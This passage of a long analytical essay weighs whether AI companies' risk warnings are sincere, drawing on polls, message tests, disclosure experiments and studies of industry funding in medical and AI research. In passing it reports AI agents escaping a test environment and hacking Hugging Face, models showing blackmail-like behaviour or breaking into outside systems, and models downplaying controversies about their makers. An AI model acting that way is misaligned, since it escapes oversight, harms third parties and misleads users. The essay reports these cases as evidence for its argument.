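The stock is the largest item. If the gift amounts to 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $64 billion at Cameron's valuation of Anthropic on its first day of trading. Few companies would give away that much for good publicity, so the gift is evidence that the founders care about more than money. But someone who believed AI was perfectly safe could be equally generous.

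Anthropic's support for export controls is the weakest example, because the company would have a commercial reason to support them even if its leaders weren't concerned about AI risk. The biology filters are more convincing. Rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and biologists joke about how strict they are, so they cost the company ordinary sales every day. Like the Mythos delay, though, they mostly guard against misuse by people.

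Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions had substantial costs and doubts that any of them was a scheme, but he thinks circumstances forced several of them on Anthropic. A company can take real precautions while helping to speed up the race whose profits pay for them.

### The bill from Washington

Anthropic's defenders often cite its poor relations with the Trump administration as proof that its warnings are sincere. Some of that trouble followed from the warnings, including the attacks by Sacks, Trump and Senator Moreno, but nobody has shown that these attacks cost the company a particular contract or sale.

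Other costs came from its support for regulation, which set it against Sacks and the investors behind Leading the Future. A company could provoke the same opponents by supporting a strict privacy law, even if it never mentioned extinction.

The most expensive dispute was over how the military could use Claude. In early 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic's $200 million defence agreement was already worth less than 3% of its annual revenue in October 2025, but the label also threatened its business with other military suppliers.

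This dispute was mainly about who sets the terms for military use, but one of Anthropic's arguments did concern control. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without human oversight. The claim is modest, and Anthropic risked losing business by acting on it, so the company's conduct supports it better than it supports the warnings about superintelligence.

The government's order stopping Fable 5 is harder to classify. Officials may have acted because of what the model could do, because they already disliked Anthropic, or both. If Anthropic's own warnings persuaded them that the model was dangerous, the order is a direct example of a warning hurting the company that gave it.

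Anthropic's later warnings are better evidence of sincerity than its early ones, because by the time it made them it knew how the administration would react. After Sacks's attack in October 2025, Amodei emphasised how much he and the White House agreed on. Eleven months later he called for a slowdown anyway, shortly before a stock market listing that made good relations with the government especially valuable. But if Anthropic expected the midterm elections to weaken Trump, it might have decided that it could risk angering him.

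## How listeners react to warnings from interested sources

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but only to listeners who know that he gave up his shares and think about why. Audiences may not give a claim the credibility it deserves based on the evidence for it and the speaker's incentives. They may ignore a sound warning because a company gave it, or believe a weak one because they have heard of the speaker. Researchers can measure how credible an audience finds a claim without knowing whether the claim is true.

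### Sincere but not trusted

More Americans think AI executives believe their own warnings than think the warnings are marketing. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26% said such statements were meant to make AI products look more powerful or important, which closely matches the charge that the warnings are hype. Serazio argued that a warning can be both sincere and promotional.

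Far fewer people trust the same executives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 24% of American adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. The two results are compatible because Aikin's trustworthy speaker is competent and fair as well as sincere. Someone can think that Altman is truly worried without wanting to rely on his judgment.

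Distrust of the companies has not led most people to dismiss the danger. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The other 27% were unconcerned or gave no opinion, so at least 47% of adults must both distrust the leaders and worry about survival. They behave roughly like the Bayesian listener in the earlier example, who gave less weight to an interested speaker's warning but did not take it as a sign of safety. Distrust could also add to the fear, since a dangerous technology is more worrying when it is controlled by people one doesn't trust.

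The same poll gives Amodei some support in his argument with the investor Gavin Baker, who blamed him for turning Americans against AI. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Anthropic's cemetery advertisement, Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown all came between the two polls. But other news may have offset their effect, and people can expect AI to help in their daily lives and still fear its long-term consequences.

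Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on trust in the companies either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more likely to want it regulated, but that trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

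AI companies are unpopular in Britain too. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the largest ones. But YouGov found in *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, so the public doesn't yet see AI companies quite the way critics such as Kayser-Bril do.

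### Famous names and a real incident

Polls show what people think after months of news, but not which messages changed their minds. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to find out by running dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen to a script. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups.

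Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious removed the three names and told the story of the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer sounded like implausible fearmongering.

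This result fits the distinction between testimony and evidence. The first script relied on three executives' word for the danger, while the second described a real event that doubtful listeners could look up. The executives' financial stakes have no bearing on whether the agents broke in. The event was also a failure of control, which makes it more relevant than general statements about extinction.

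However, Engagious's test could not separate the effect of the names from the effect of the incident. A vivid story might have persuaded people just as well with the three names left in. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Several weeks of news also passed. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, and focus groups are usually too small to measure differences precisely.

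Even if the names did put conservatives off, money may not have been the reason. They could have disliked the three men's politics, or taken their view from President Trump, who dismisses the danger. The gap between parties was narrower in the Politico poll, which didn't mention the executives. In that poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

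Participants doubted optimistic claims as well as warnings. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, they doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy. They did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious itself calls these arguments weak, so a better script might have been more convincing.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran a larger message test, with 1,063 people, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger that nobody has experienced. Several of them work for campaigning or communications organisations,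 which have an interest in finding messages that work but no obvious reason to prefer one theme.

This is some evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is an easy way to influence the public. It is weaker evidence about sales, because Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to mobilise citizens, and a message that fails to bring people to a protest might still impress an investor.

People who choose to listen for longer can react differently. At the Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It*, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% over a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the effect depended on how much people already knew. Of the attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20%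 of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

Experts may be better at spotting weak steps in an argument, or they may have heard this one before. Only 89 people answered both surveys, and no comparison group heard the same arguments from someone without a book to promote, so the event cannot show whether the speakers' interests made a difference.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

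The distraction charge also implies that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not decide afterwards which results to treat as tests of the theory.

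One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Depending on the experiment, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

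The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would appear to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
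|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
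| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result that fits the distraction charge is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in May, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. The June experiment did not reproduce it. The true change, based on the June figures, was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. The June experiment is also the better test, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

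Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

But the experiments measured immediate reactions to a few minutes of reading, and participants could worry about everything at once. A congressional committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, and so does an editor with one front page. Critics such as Kayser-Bril worry about that kind of limited attention, which the experiments did not measure. Researchers could measure it by counting hearings, bills and news stories about discrimination and deepfakes before and after well-known warnings, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning, so they cannot say whether readers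 would have reacted differently to the same words from a company that sells AI.

### What people do when they know about the money

Medicine has better evidence on that question. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave physicians summaries of trials of invented drugs, varying both how rigorous the trial was and who had paid for it. The physicians discounted industry-funded trials even when they were rigorous. A rigorous design is supposed to keep the sponsor's wishes from affecting the result, so the physicians were treating something close to an argument like testimony, whose credibility depends on its source.

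They had some reason to be suspicious. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* notes that industry-funded trials report positive conclusions more often than other trials do, and that internal documents from lawsuits have shown companies publishing selectively. It also describes a randomised trial among general practitioners, which found no evidence that stating the funding or conflict of interest had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. So doctors don't always react strongly to a sponsor's name, and when they do, it is hard to say how much of the reaction is mistaken.

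Disclosure can also change the advice itself. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict, and that listeners generally did not discount the advice enough. As an invented example, suppose an adviser gains if a client overestimates the value of a jar of coins worth $20. Without disclosure, the adviser might say $24, and the client might subtract $1 out of ordinary caution and guess $23. With disclosure, the adviser might say $28, and the client might subtract $3 and guess $25. Disclosure has made the client more sceptical, but the guess is further from the truth.

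In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons for the extra bias. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned and can look after themselves.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratory settings that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If so, disclosure will help listeners least when the speaker is sincere. Amodei, for example, may sincerely believe that Anthropic should be one of the companies building AI. The public can't tell from the value of his shares whether the money has affected that belief, or by how much.

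Reputation might work better than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But clients can punish bad advice only after learning what was in the jar, and outsiders rarely learn whether a developer's safeguards were as strong as it said.

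Disclosing financial interests is still useful, because without disclosure outsiders would not know which claims to check. But these experiments suggest that disclosure alone is not enough to deal with a conflict of interest.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI from a company with a stake and from someone without one. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants rated that effect on a scale from −100 to 100. Good news raised the rating by about 20 points when it came from a scientist and 21 when it came from a journalist, while bad news lowered it by about 28 and 30 points respectively. The messenger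 made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, the preference for refrigerators with AI.

Neither the scientist nor the journalist had anything to gain, so comparing them doesn't show that people are indifferent to who is speaking. Americans may well treat two disinterested messengers alike and still distrust a company.

Brodeur and his colleagues also found that good news about AI's energy use made participants more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, while bad news made them say they would use AI less in future. There is little experimental evidence on whether bad news about AI increases demand for it. This study suggests that it does not among ordinary customers, although energy use is a very different concern from extinction.

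A suitable experiment would give participants a short statement about whether people can control a certain model. Half, chosen at random, would read a warning and the other half a reassurance. Each version would name the speaker as a chief executive with shares, an employee who had given up their shares, or an academic with no company money, or would name no speaker, with the wording otherwise unchanged. The experimenters would ask for participants' beliefs beforehand and measure how much the statement changed those beliefs. That would show whether people discount warnings and reassurances from companies equally, and whether they notice a sacrifice like Coxon's.

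These combinations make eight groups. If answers on a five-point scale have a typical standard deviation of 1.2, around 360 people per group would be enough to detect a quarter-point difference between two groups. The total of about 2,900 people is smaller than any of the three samples Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Another version could replace the bare statement with an account of a real incident, which would settle the question Engagious could not.

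Such an experiment would still measure only how credible listeners find claims. To learn whether listeners discount too much or too little, researchers would need claims they could check. They could take developers' old predictions about what their models would do in tests whose results are now known, and ask people who don't know the results to judge the predictions with and without the speaker's name and shareholding. If people judged more accurately without that information, focusing on the money would have made them worse at telling true claims from false ones.

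## Whether the source of funding changes AI safety research

The physicians who marked down industry-funded drug trials had good reason if drug companies' money changes what trials find. Researchers call this a funding effect, meaning a measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. Medical researchers have looked for it for decades. AI researchers started much later and have mostly counted who pays, which subjects papers cover and how often others cite them.

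### The funding effect in medicine

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method for testing whether funding affects drug trial results. Researchers collect trials of one type of drug, sort them by who paid, and compare the outcomes. They can do this because most trial reports declare their funding and trials of similar drugs measure similar outcomes.

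Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions means industry-sponsored studies reached them 1.34 times as often as other studies. If 60% of other studies favoured a product, about 80% of industry-sponsored ones would.

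| What the review compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between a study's results and its conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

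The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They had too little data on harms to tell. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the effect probably arises when researchers interpret their data.

Sponsored studies were better than the others at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The two groups were about equal on the other standard checks. A referee who looked only at methods would have rated the sponsored studies at least as highly, and would not have seen why their conclusions were more favourable.

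A risk ratio above 1 does not prove bias, because companies may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed. The same doubt applies to newer figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, where results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with other funders as well. The other funders may have limited the sponsor's influence, or they may have chosen drugs that were less likely to succeed.

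Industry funding does not always push results in the sponsor's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol. Studies without industry funding found larger benefits, although 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. One possible reason for the larger benefits is that a company needs to know whether its drug works before it spends heavily on human trials, while an academic needs a striking result to publish. AI developers also need accurate answers from their internal tests, since they will have to deal with a model that misbehaves. They have more reason to make the results look better when they present them to outsiders.

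A favourable sponsored drug trial, like a warning from someone with a stake in the matter, deserves less weight than an independent one, but it is not evidence that the drug fails.

### How money can bias research without fraud

Medical Xpress (2017) lists the points at which a sponsor can influence a study: the question, design, conduct, analysis, choice of what to report and "spin" in the conclusions. A sponsor can influence any of these without anyone inventing data.

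The cigarette makers' research council used its grants to influence which questions scientists studied. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the lawyers who controlled the grants rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. They instead funded research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and basic cancer research that left out tobacco. Much of this was good science. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

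*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of influence on the analysis. When Meta's researchers measured whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no effect. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 election used a stricter standard. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after the team corrected for the number of tests, so they reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, and Hoes and Gilardi made a similar one. But the election result would still have met the standard Meta's researchers used for well-being.

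A sponsor can also change a field by choosing whom to support. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team call this industrial selection. Imagine 100 honest researchers who each publish one paper a year on a company's product. Half of them use a method that finds harm in 20% of studies, and the other half use one that finds it in 60%, so 40% of all papers report harm. If the company's grants allow each researcher in the first group to publish three papers a year, the share of papers reporting harm falls to 30%, although no researcher has changed their mind or adjusted a result.

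### Why AI safety is harder to test

A drug company wants its trials to show that the drug works, but it is less obvious what result an AI developer wants from safety research. Anthropic has reported behaviour resembling blackmail in its own models. This could worry customers, but critics who accuse AI companies of hype would say that it serves as advertising because it makes the models look clever. Anyone measuring the effect of funding would have to decide beforehand whether such a finding suits the sponsor, and Anthropic's critics and defenders would disagree about that.

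A developer may also benefit from an alarming paper if the paper describes a problem that the developer knows how to fix or that its competitors handle worse. The closest equivalent to a drug trial is a study of whether a particular safeguard works. The developer has a clear interest in the result of such a study, because it wants to be able to sell the model.

The results of AI safety papers are also hard to pool because the papers differ too much. Hundreds of medical trials may measure the same change in cholesterol, while AI researchers keep inventing new tests for new models. Medicine also has registries that list trials before they begin, which helps outsiders notice missing results. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their colleagues point out that journals do not usually require such registration for research on technology.

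### How much of the research has industry money behind it

Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison of large technology companies with cigarette makers has strongly influenced the present debate. They searched the published CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 professors who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Adding graduate funding and past jobs raised the number to 32.

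These figures show how many researchers had been exposed to company money, not whether it affected their work. Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 had received such grants, also 58%. A company that wanted to buy influence over ethics in particular would presumably have given more grants to the people who wrote about it. With graduate funding and past jobs included, however, the ethics researchers were somewhat more exposed than AI professors as a whole, at 97% compared with 88%.

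Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they studied only four elite universities and cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, since courts have not forced these companies to release internal documents as they did with tobacco companies. They also admit that they chose tobacco as a comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction". Google has also treated funding as a reason to doubt research, when it questioned work by Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a competitor, had funded it.

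Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced chatbots. About 28% of all the papers, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author from a company. They note that the field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, though journals often asked the same people to do so.

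Where journals do require a declaration, many authors leave out their ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in leading journals. About half had an author who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. The study defines ties broadly, including even writing a paper with a Microsoft employee about something unrelated to the company. Still, if social media researchers so often omit their ties, AI researchers probably do too.

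*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, contains a more useful declaration. It says that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but did not influence the data or the interpretation, and that some funders of the research groups involved were among the companies studied. Readers therefore know to examine the design, which is one of the stages at which a sponsor can influence a result.

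### Citations

Industry-funded AI research is cited more often than other AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, identifying funders from each paper's acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. For 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

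They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% in the other groups. These percentages are misleading. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. It was 570 for the industry-funded papers and 893 for those with other funding, so a paper needed more citations to count as highly cited in the second group. The index also rises more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number makes a large group look worse. The medians avoid both problems and still favour industry.

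Gnewuch and Ruas's title also refers to the "greater insularity" of industry-funded papers, which cited one another about two percentage points more than average. But all three groups preferred to cite papers with their own kind of funding, and industry-funded papers had the weakest preference.

Well-funded teams may get more citations because they release widely used software and models, or because they hire people who are already well known. Papers by company employees often list no funder, so the study may have counted some of them as unfunded. The figures show that industry-funded work reaches more people. Any bias in it would therefore spread further, but we can't tell from citation counts whether it is biased.

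### Topics

Company researchers and academics choose somewhat different subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper.

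Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, and "severely neglect" the harms that appear once people use them. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the high-risk areas the study examined, but only 6% of university papers did, so academics neglected these areas almost as much. The table converts the study's counts into rates.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
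|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation and spam | 5 | 15 |
| Medical uses | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |

Companies published twice as often as universities on accuracy and a third as often on misinformation. Commercial interest could explain both, since customers complain when a chatbot invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. But the company rates rest on only 24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, and Strauss's team found them by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

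Company money has not drawn research away from the question of control. Safety and reliability accounted for 16% of companies' papers, compared with 12% of universities', and much of the companies' work concerned alignment. Critics who call the question of control a distraction could cite this as evidence. Strauss and colleagues partly agree with them, attributing the pattern to concern about existential risk as well as to commerce. Their funders include the Omidyar Network, which has supported critics of large technology companies, and their choice of "high-risk" subjects reflects a view about which harms deserve more study.

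*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, most of them independent. It looked at how they covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of data workers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Independent researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, people who build models said such reporting was a low priority unless it helped customers adopt the product or the law required it.

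Part of this gap comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for independent papers by subject, so it found papers that treated each subject at length, whereas a release report has to cover everything about a model. The interviews are better evidence that commercial priorities affect what developers choose to report. The study does not show that the conclusions developers do report are wrong.

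Social media research provides the clearest measured difference in topics. Bak-Coleman and West's team sorted its 295 articles into five groups. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in the group on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in the group on how platforms work. This pattern would fit a company preference for research that blames users, but the team acknowledges that it cannot prove the companies caused it. Companies may instead have given researchers more data about users than about their algorithms.

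### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent papers on AI safety. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that later work use their dataset to see whether papers with company authors present findings differently. They also suggest following individual researchers to see how their papers change after they join a company.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that AI companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and saw a problem in people assuming the companies' scientists must be right. Several others doubted how rigorous or neutral industry research is. One participant said that people in AI safety can be prejudiced against academic research too. The interviews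 were mainly about experiments on human subjects, so these were passing remarks, and nobody checked them against actual papers.

Researchers could compare papers with different funding sources that test the same kind of safeguard, such as filters that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. They would remove the names and funding statements, then ask experts to judge whether each paper favours the safeguard and whether its data support its conclusion. About 80 papers in each funding group would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as 60% against 80%. The experts should be human, because *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI models play down controversies about the companies that made them.

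Finding a fully independent group of researchers would be hard, because many university authors have worked for AI companies or hope to, and nearly all of them study the companies' models.

### Models, computing power and jobs

Researchers may need access and information from a company as well as funding. Abdalla and Abdalla write that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they treat as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest. Reuel's team found that only the developer can reliably report where training data came from or what a model cost to build.

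Companies can use this position to select their critics. In the 2020 election project, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the academics could recruit only colleagues who had already worked with Meta on an earlier data-sharing project. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and the published papers did not disclose them. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team compare this to installing air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

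An AI developer could do something similar by giving researchers a version of a model with stronger safeguards than customers receive. Researchers can depend less on developers by studying models that anyone can download, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that people worry about most.

Money also affects which methods researchers choose. A researcher interviewed by Bo's team estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon an experiment on how people work with AI because it would have cost $300,000 and a grant had fallen through. Companies can afford such experiments, and they have millions of users to study.

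The prospect of a job may have the most lasting influence, because it affects people who have never taken a company's money. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to choose a subject that interests Anthropic and to be polite about its models. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by companies and universities, but noted that researchers constantly move between the two. None of the studies measured how hoping for a job affects what researchers write.

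### Research that companies held back

The best-known case is Timnit Gebru's. She helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and in 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove her name from it. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team write that the company fired her after she refused, though Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google failed to suppress the paper, which appeared the next year and became famous, but other employees could see that her job there had ended over the dispute. In leaked documents from the same period, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

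The dispute at OpenAI concerned economics. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the company's economics team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI had allegedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as which jobs AI might replace.

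OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work on both benefits and harms. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal message whose writer did not object to discussing hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" and to build solutions. If a company publishes problems only after it has solutions, it will publish the worst ones last, however responsible that approach sounds.

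Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 and said he would be freer to publish in the nonprofit sector. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research. In 2023 Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic.

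Meta has faced the most serious allegations. Four employees gave Congress documents that they said showed that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children in virtual reality and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, no later audit of Meta's files could recover all the evidence, because some of it was never collected.

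Companies also keep research secret for reasons unrelated to their reputation. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited a report that the company may be holding papers back to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company withheld a paper to protect its reputation or its competitive position, but in both cases they know less about the models than the company does.

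None of these cases involves a company suppressing evidence that people had lost control of a model. Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI discouraged research on risk comes closest, but he gave no specific example. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, though such incidents would have been hard to hide. The evidence that companies withhold research is therefore stronger for research on jobs, children and discrimination than for research on control.

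### Safety research for show

Research can be accurate and still be safetywashing if its main use is to make a company look responsible. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team call some joint projects "performative collaboration" and compare them with greenwashing. One of their examples is Meta's current work with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes research transparency. Selected academics receive data about teenage users but are not allowed to request the content those users saw. Meta's internal research had linked certain content, such as posts about eating disorders, to teenagers with poor body image. Without the content data, the academics could do flawless work and still be unable to find that kind of harm.

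The Partnership on AI has drawn a similar complaint. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found it in 2016 to study how AI affects society, and civil liberties groups and universities joined. Abdalla and Abdalla quote members who concluded that the nonprofits had no power and mainly lent the companies legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights group, left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

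Safetywashing can also come from the way researchers measure safety. Richard Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A model may score higher on a truthfulness test, for instance, because it has learned more facts. A developer could present an ordinary improvement in its product as progress on safety. Universities also create and use such tests, so funding does not cause the problem, but companies have more to gain from the confusion.

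### Donors who own shares in AI companies

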